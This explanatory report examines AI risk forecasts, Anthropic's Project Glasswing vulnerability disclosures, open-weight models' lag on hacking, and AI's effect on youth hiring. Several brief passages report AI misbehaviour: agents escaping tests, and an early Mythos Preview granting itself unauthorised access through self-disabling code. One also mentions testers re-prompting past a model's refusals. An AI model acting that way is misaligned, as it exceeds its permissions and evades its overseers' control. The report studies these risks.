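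The most recent large survey of researchers is the fourth by AI Impacts, which also ran the 2016 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited in December 2024 replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Their date for the automation of all occupations was still much later, 2098, and the gap between the two dates remains a puzzle.

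The results were more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled. It is good evidence of what the wider research community believed at the end of 2024. A government may find the direction of the forecasts more useful than the date, since the forecast arrival moved 19 years closer while only eight and a half years passed.

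People who run AI companies have tended to give earlier dates than the panels. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen in any general sense. Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. These executives' access to unreleased models is a reason to listen to them, but such predictions also help them raise money.

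*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts AI's performance only on text-based tasks, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. The improvement was broad and steady, which should make problems easier to anticipate, but it is little help in predicting when employers will trust the results.

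### How experts rank the risks

The World Economic Forum asks business leaders, officials and academics how severe global risks will be over two years and over ten. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, which drew on more than 1,300 answers, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. In the 2024 edition, AI ranked 29th over two years and 6th over ten.

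The two-year period in the 2024 ranking has now ended, and the end of its ten-year period is two years closer. If respondents had been tracking an approaching danger, AI should have begun to rise in the short-term list. But a ranking shows only relative positions, so respondents may have grown more worried about AI and even more worried about wars and trade conflicts. AI also worsens two risks that were listed separately, misinformation and cyber insecurity, which ranked second and sixth over two years. The rankings show what leaders will probably pay attention to, but they are a poor guide to when AI will do harm.

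Specialists are more worried about the near future. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which a single hurricane can cause. American regulators value a life saved at more than $10 million, so by their standard a million deaths would be over a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

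Portfolio reports that when the AI Impacts respondents considered the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Half of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They seem to consider loss of control less certain than false information, but not negligible.

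### Where the problems stand in December 2026

In the table, a problem is "present" if people are already suffering the harm repeatedly, even if worse is to come. It is "arriving" if the ability or the first effects exist but the serious harm has not spread. "Uncertain date" means that nobody has a sound basis for saying when the serious harm will come, or whether it will. Biological misuse is in this last group because an attack needs an attacker, materials and laboratory skill as well as help from AI. The AI ability may be close. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

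| Problem | Where people placed it about ten years ago | Status in December 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair automated decisions | Already present | Still present, in more areas of life | Present |
| Liability for AI agents | Near for cars, remote for software | Agents have broken into real systems; the first lawsuits are pending | Present |
| Fraud and impersonation | Within about five years | Criminals use faked voices and video | Present |
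| Attacks on software | Within about five years | AI finds and exploits flaws in real systems | Present |
| False information and manipulation | Within about five years | Fakes are cheap and AI is highly persuasive; large effects on elections remain unproven | Present |
| Job loss | Within ten years, starting with drivers | Drivers still have jobs; evidence on young office workers is mixed | Arriving |
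| Concentration of power | A worry when OpenAI began in 2015, but without a date | A few companies hold the strongest models, some of them unreleased | Arriving |
| AI research too fast for institutions | About a century away, judging by when researchers expected AI to do their jobs | AI does a growing share of research at leading companies | Arriving |
| Biological misuse | Seldom on lists of AI's dangers | Developers restrict their models; no known mass-casualty attack has used AI | Uncertain date |
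| Loss of control | Not imminent, perhaps centuries away | Agents have escaped from tests, but nobody has lost control permanently | Uncertain date |
| Gradual disempowerment | Seldom discussed | No agreed way to measure it | Uncertain date |

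## Software security in 2026 as a test of whether defenders have time

Software security is the only entry in that table where a company deliberately gave defenders extra time and then published figures on how they used it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and gave selected defenders access first. Anthropic's records since then allow rough estimates of both warning time and adaptation time.

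### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner's starting point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level already reached gets cheaper. Mosaic matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years.

A government that wants to watch the most advanced AI can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters. But to keep a given AI capability from criminals, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

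Toner concludes that trying to keep such an ability scarce indefinitely would fail, and that people would lose a lot of freedom along the way. But she thinks opposing restriction does nothing by itself to reduce the danger. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar, and plan for recovery from large attacks. She offers these as sketches, since she is not a security specialist.

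Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer, though either helps only if defenders use the extra time. The first is to delay its end through limited restrictions, such as the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The second is to start it earlier by forecasting particular abilities better. For example, AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

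Toner acknowledges that this may not work. The buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about society's chances. She also excludes loss of control from the argument because, she writes, societies have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than people.

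### Mythos Preview and the length of the buffer

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public, but invited about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud business, to use it through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned that attackers would gain more than defenders because the existing system for repairing flaws was not designed for such models.

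Under that system, the people responsible for a program write a patch, a small update that removes the flaw, and then everyone who uses the program has to install it. Until both have happened, an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it.

Anthropic explained its decision in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. It said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it expected many companies to have equally capable models soon.

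In July, Britain's AISI estimated how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the cyber abilities of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave the models 70 separate security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the tasks as closed models released four months before it, and about as well on the simulated networks as one released almost seven months before it. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

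Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, though it measures general ability, not hacking specifically. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the models' best performance.

A buffer of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would end between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against that kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview had been one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and AISI's July results did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump on schedule. None of the open-weight models it had tested by then was close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 stalled after about the eleventh step of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, whereas Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3, another open-weight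 model, so its results do not show whether the buffer has since ended.

Once it closes, nobody can reopen it, because a developer can ban users of a closed model or withdraw the model, but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The safeguards in the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. Price will not stop many attackers either. A full simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

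Some critics doubt that there was much of a buffer to begin with. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a fantastic PR move, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), published on the critic's blog flyingpenguin, reports that all eight open-weight models tested could reproduce one of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries. But recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is much easier than discovering it. AISI's simulations are better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, but they measure how well a model carries out an attack, whereas Schneier's complaint was about finding flaws in real programs.

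Attackers also didn't have to wait for an open-weight model. AISI saw a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which customers could use from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could still watch for misuse and ban people. But as with GPT-2, one company's restraint delayed access only until a competitor released a similar model.

### Counting the repairs

Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on these programs. Claude first lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is, and reports the real ones to the people who maintain the program, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic also sends some reports directly, without the outside check, and some maintainers ask for this.

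By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws it rated high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and most of that time was still left. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers also already had too many reports to handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

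The November figures caused more confusion. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that maintainers had publicly fixed only 217 of 5,276 validated flaws, and that this was less than 0.5% of all the flaws Anthropic said it had found. The 217 fixes are 0.57% of that total and 4.1% of the 5,276. The 5,276 flaws were also not all validated, since many never had an outside check. That number is the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger minus 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals.

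The ledger listed 217 fixes on the same day that Anthropic's dashboard, a separate page of totals, showed 629 patched flaws. The share of flaws patched depends heavily on which count one uses and what one divides it by.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 530 | 14.2% |
| 22 May | All flaws reported | 97 | 1,596 | 6.1% |
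| 2 November | All flaws reported (dashboard) | 629 | 5,087 | 12.4% |
| 2 November | Ledger entries, less duplicates and withdrawals | 217 | 5,276 | 4.1% |
| 2 November | All candidates, checked or not | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled in a little over five months, to about one in eight. This compares the May and November figures for all flaws, which make the fairest comparison because they use the same basis. The May figures come from the dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

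The ledger's count of fixes is almost certainly too low. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found 27 fixes listed in June (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), 202 in September, just after Anthropic had added a large batch of entries, and 217 in November. Anthropic probably updates this part of its records rarely and incompletely, since volunteers are unlikely to have fixed 175 flaws over the summer and then almost stopped. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already had 421 patched flaws when the ledger had 202. He has also found 442 published CVEs, the numbered public records of known flaws, that credit Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger's fixes.

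Even the dashboard probably misses some repairs. A maintainer may fix a flaw quietly, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a patch only if it came after the report, which leaves out flaws fixed while Anthropic's report was waiting to go out. The dashboard can also overstate how well people are protected, which matters more to the public. It counts a flaw as patched once a patch exists, though millions of computers may not have installed it.

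### When finding outpaces fixing

Garrity's November analysis for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the records with those from two months earlier. The table lists his figures along with the dashboard's count of patches.

| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
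| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

Garrity used the figure of 15 and called the result damning. With the better figure of 208, Claude still produced about 57 new candidates for every flaw that maintainers patched. Many of those candidates will turn out to be trivial or duplicates, but excluding them would not close the gap.

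The queue of flaws reported to maintainers but not yet patched is a firmer measure. In the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws, about 21 a day, and maintainers patched 532, about 3 a day. The queue nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to clear it.

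Defenders won't need to fix every flaw in the queue, and they take the serious ones first. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, so a buffer of several months is plenty for any single flaw. Defenders run short of time because thousands of flaws arrive together and the same few people have to read about all of them.

Checking is slow too. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of those. In October, when about 6,000 of 29,000 had been reviewed, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it still had too few people to check its models' findings. The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this shortage by sending unchecked findings straight to maintainers who sign up for them. Reports go out faster, but the maintainers have to check them.

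A flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unfixed, because somebody else may find it. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private list for reporting flaws in its core "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting flaws that others had already found, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Garrity also sees evidence of this in the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, but that evidence is weaker. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug, so most of the rise probably comes from Anthropic tidying its records.

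Anthropic also no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months. For flaws that it reports from January 2027, it will publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90 and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, and the deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. The change protects users from flaws that attackers have already rediscovered. But it also gives volunteers a third of the time to fix a serious flaw, and some of Anthropic's reports of serious flaws are already still open after 90 days.

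### Paid staff and volunteers

Organisations with their own security staff have coped much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an earlier Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its monthly batches of patches to keep growing for some time. Kumari writes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google has patched 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported.

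These examples come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to choose good ones, but its figures also show open-source fixes lagging behind those at businesses. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. That is about 100 a day, some thirty times the rate in Anthropic's open-source programme. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses repairing code they controlled, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The open-source licence isn't the obstacle, since Firefox is open-source too and Mozilla pays people to fix it.

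Many widely used programs have nobody in that position. An executive at the security firm Tenable told Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, that someone writes a tool for their own problem and shares it, and companies come to depend on it without anyone having planned for that. In October OpenAI's researchers found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web, which raised the question of who was supposed to look after such software. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and by August was getting about 70.

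The best record of what this is like comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices. In January 2026 he ended curl's cash rewards for reporting flaws because so many submissions were AI-written nonsense. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the nonsense had practically gone and the problem was now a high volume of good reports. Curl had received hundreds within a few months, all involving AI. People who dislike AI advise him to ignore these reports, but he replies that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

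Curl's maintainers then joined OSS Scanner, and on 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the results of the team's review of all 45.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

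The scanner found something wrong in 41 of the 45 cases, but in most of them its report was incorrect about whether the problem mattered. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described. Some of the suggested patches were almost ready to use, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs had still not been dealt with. Stenberg is reconsidering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remain so trivial.

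Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and the scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity. The scanner did better in an earlier test, in which professional testers examined 97 findings that it had rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)). Claude does tend to exaggerate severity, though. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, against 51.3% for the maintainers. When nearly every finding is rated high or critical, a volunteer with little time cannot use the ratings to decide what to read first.

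### Whether the feared attacks came

As of November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, or 0.45%. Garrity thinks this undermines the alarm Anthropic raised when it launched Glasswing.

It would look much the same if Glasswing had worked. Anthropic found and reported all 442 flaws, so defenders had a head start on them. Flaws that criminals discovered with AI would appear in the figures for software as a whole, which are more reassuring. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but that the number attackers had exploited was not growing. This is the best evidence against the Cloud Security Alliance's fear, at least for its first few months. But a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure how much damage each one did, and the half-year ended in June, before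 anyone expected criminals to have an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview.

Events in the autumn were closer to what people had feared. Anthropic reported a rare kind of flaw that lets a stranger take over certain Linux servers without logging in. The developers of Linux had a fix by mid-October, but at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported on 6 November that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and had seen what looked like attackers searching for them. Nobody had yet seen large-scale attacks.

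The same article reports that in mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux, and it produced 948 working ways to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a computer. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each, whereas a well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. During the ten-day search, other people patched more than 100 flaws of this type and were publicly discussing about 300 more. OpenAI is reporting its discoveries to the developers, starting with the worst, but a criminal group with an equivalent model would need only one of them.

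### Gold Eagle and the industry coalitions

Governments and companies quickly recognised the shortage of repair capacity. Within about three months of Anthropic's announcement, industry had started at least five projects to help fix open-source software, and in July the US government launched its own, called Gold Eagle. It is meant to be a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and gets them patched, for both open-source software and the companies that run critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are due to take part. The White House promised unprecedented speed and scale using the government's existing powers and resources, so Gold Eagle did not have to wait for Congress. The available figures describe its purpose and not its results, so it is unclear whether it has patched much.

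The largest private effort is Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are backing with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. A customer reports a flaw in the exact version of a program it uses, and Red Hat writes and tests a patch for that version. Athena, run by the software company Chainguard, pools flaws that its members have found with restricted models such as Mythos Preview, and had processed over 40,000 by early July. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to help maintainers more directly, with a shared team that responds to flaws and a standard procedure for reporting them. A group of financial firms set up one of the other two efforts, and a group led by Nvidia set up the other.

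Some of this help goes first to organizations that already had the most resources. Athena's members get repaired versions of programs before the flaws become public. Lightwell's early adopters include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa, and its tailored repairs were at first available only to founding partners. This is a reasonable way to protect the banking system, and both projects also work with the original maintainers on public fixes. But a school or small hospital that runs the same software will usually have to wait for those fixes.

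Anthropic has given $4 million directly to open-source security organisations and set aside another $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can be used to find flaws and draft patches, but they can't pay maintainers, whose attention the figures show to be scarce. Maintainers also need time to come to trust whoever offers them a patch, and money doesn't easily speed that up.

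Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed duties to report vulnerabilities (TNW, 2026). Legislators had planned these duties long before Mythos Preview. Reporting adds paperwork to repairs at a busy time, but it should also help authorities learn sooner which flaws attackers are using.

Recognizing the problem took days and making most of the decisions took about three months, much faster than with car safety or smoking. Implementation has lagged. The volunteers' queue was still growing in November, when a buffer of 4 to 7 months would already have run out.

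### Why biology and loss of control may be different

Software is a favourable case for defenders. A model that can find a flaw can usually help to write the patch. Copying the patch then takes almost no effort, and a phone can install it overnight. The industry also had decades of practice at reporting flaws privately and numbering them, so Glasswing could use existing procedures.

Biological defence has few of these advantages. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, storing protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many diseases. AI can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and inject it into patients one at a time. In 2020, Britain first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was a record but still longer than the whole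 buffer AISI measured for hacking.

AISI cautions that its figures apply only to hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. Biological attacks also require materials and laboratory skill, which gives defenders some time that doesn't depend on AI models. But a backlog like the one in open-source software would be much harder to accept if each item were a way to start an epidemic.

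The buffer is the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability to people who would misuse it. Loss of control has no such buffer, because danger from the model's own behaviour exists as soon as the first model does, inside the company that built it. Glasswing kept Mythos Preview away from criminals, but Anthropic's staff and about 50 partners were already using it. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the model had once given itself access it was not supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself after running.

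## Jobs and how fast workers can adjust

Volunteers fell behind on software repairs because there were too few of them to fix flaws as fast as AI found them. The labour market is similarly limited by how fast workers can retire, retrain or find other work when AI takes over their tasks. If they can keep pace with the loss of work, even a very large change need not leave many of them unemployed.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

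AI use has spread quickly, but far fewer firms have reorganised around it, as happened with electric motors in factories. Reorganising can mean changing how many clerks a firm hires or who checks the results.

Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, between late February and early April 2026. They found that 67% used generative AI, ranging from 64% of firms with fewer than 50 employees to 83% of those with 1,000 or more. But only 31% of the firms using it had seen any gain in productivity, and 38% of firms said their main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it. In a later Banque de France study of about 6,000 firms, roughly one in ten reported intensive use.

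Close to 50% of American workers have adopted AI. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share of Canadians who regularly use AI at work at 29%. Much of that difference may arise because the Canadian figure counts only regular users, while someone who tried a chatbot twice can count as an adopter.

Customer support is further along in adopting AI than most work, but even there AI seldom works alone. Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, found that AI resolved 9% of support conversations by itself, while 76% involved both AI and a person, according to ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026). Companies have a strong financial incentive to automate more. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and that an AI agent would handle it for pennies. It adds that some companies dismissed their call-centre staff and soon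 had to rehire them.

Firms in the French survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). But in a survey of the wider euro area, manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, 2026). That may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

### What the 2026 employment studies found

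Most of these studies rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could technically do or assist with, whether or not any employer uses it for that work. For the French ranking, economists had AI agents score 16,740 skills from 0 to 5, then lowered the scores of tasks that need experience or human contact. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, accounting clerks scored 99 and childminders 1, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*.

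*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris combined administrative hiring records with the survey of firms. Statistics Canada used its labour force survey, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs counted call-centre workers worldwide for *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI* gives the Philippine contact-centre industry's own figures.

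| Workers studied | Period | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 22–25 in more exposed jobs | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment down 11% | Up 10% for the same age group in less exposed jobs |
| French people aged 21–29 in the most exposed jobs | November 2022 to March 2026 | Permanent hires down 28.3% | Down 7.5% in the least exposed jobs |
| Canadians aged 15–29 in jobs where AI could replace them | Six months before November 2022 to six months before August 2026 | Hiring rate down from 3.2% to 3.0% | Down from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure |
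| Call-centre workers worldwide | Since December 2023 | Employment down 5.3% | None |
| Philippine contact-centre and back-office workers | 2024 to 2025 | Employment up 4% | None |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the American result as a gap of 19%, because

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as it did in the other jobs. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. The gap for young workers has been widening, from 15% in July 2025, while experienced workers show no comparable gap.

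The job losses among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Employment of young workers shows no similar decline in occupations where people use it mainly to help with tasks.

French firms do not seem to have replaced permanent jobs with temporary ones. Across all contract types, hiring of people in their twenties fell by 22.1% in exposed jobs and rose by 1% in physical ones, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the drop in permanent hires at 75,000 a year. Yet firms that used AI intensively had no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with other firms.

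In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell by about 18% in the jobs least exposed to AI and by only 6% in those where AI could most easily replace people.

### Why hiring falls before employment

Employers can cut hiring sharply while employment barely changes. Suppose a company has 1,000 office workers and each year replaces the 150 who leave. If AI lets it manage with 950, it can hire 100 people that year instead of 150 and dismiss nobody. Employment falls by 5% but hiring falls by a third, and only people who don't yet work there are worse off.

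When hiring slows everywhere, people also become less willing to leave. In France, 23% fewer permanent contracts ended among people in their twenties in exposed jobs. With that fall and the 28% drop in hiring, the company would take on 108 people while about 116 left, so it would shrink by less than 1% a year, and most of the change would not show up in its total number of employees.

The gap in the American payroll data also comes from reduced hiring. Fewer people are leaving exposed jobs, whether by choice or not. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, while people already in those jobs lost or left them about as often as anyone else.

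### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The American study measures how many people have jobs, and the French study measures how many permanent contracts firms sign. The Canadian figures cover people aged 15 to 29, including many teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, where hiring has been weak for reasons that have little to do with AI.

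The American payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data. In a national survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, so the finding is much more reliable for those industries than for the whole economy. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration.

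The call-centre figures are easier to reconcile. The decline in Revelio's data began in high-income countries, and the global total can fall while some of the remaining work moves to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI makes language easier to trade. The Philippine figures also include back-office work and run only to the end of 2025. The industry expects growth to slow from 4% to 2.8% in 2026.

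Punongbayan, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, adds that job growth doesn't show what effect AI had, because hiring might have been stronger without it. India may be closer to a turning point. Its top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

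When ChatGPT appeared, several other changes were making it harder for young people to find work. Interest rates had begun to rise, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and office work had moved partly online. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is wrongly blamed and that interest rates are a more plausible cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

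| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and may not suit office work well. The gap also kept widening for years after rates peaked. Education explains far more of it, though its role is hard to interpret. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But AI is also best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

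The pandemic accounts for some of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, but the first 13 only reversed the earlier rise. Similarly, the hiring rate for coding jobs in Canada fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021.

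Remote work is another possible cause of rising youth unemployment, and its effect may be impossible to separate fully from AI's. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. The French economists point out that remote work also led firms to write down their procedures, which made tasks easier to automate, and that firms with more remote work adopted generative AI sooner.

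Canada had problems of its own, including American tariffs and a large inflow of young people from abroad between 2022 and 2024. A deputy governor of its central bank said this inflow had increased competition for entry-level work, according to Western Standard's *Bank of Canada links immigration surge to rising youth unemployment crisis*. Employers' explanations don't help much, since some blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, as the French Treasury's DG Trésor notes.

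The best test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The French study attempts this and finds weaker youth hiring at firms that use AI intensively, but it measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened. American payroll records don't name the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead and found the sharpest declines where people use Claude most. AI is probably one cause of the weak hiring in office jobs, but nobody can yet say how much it contributes.

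### What happened to workers exposed to Chinese imports

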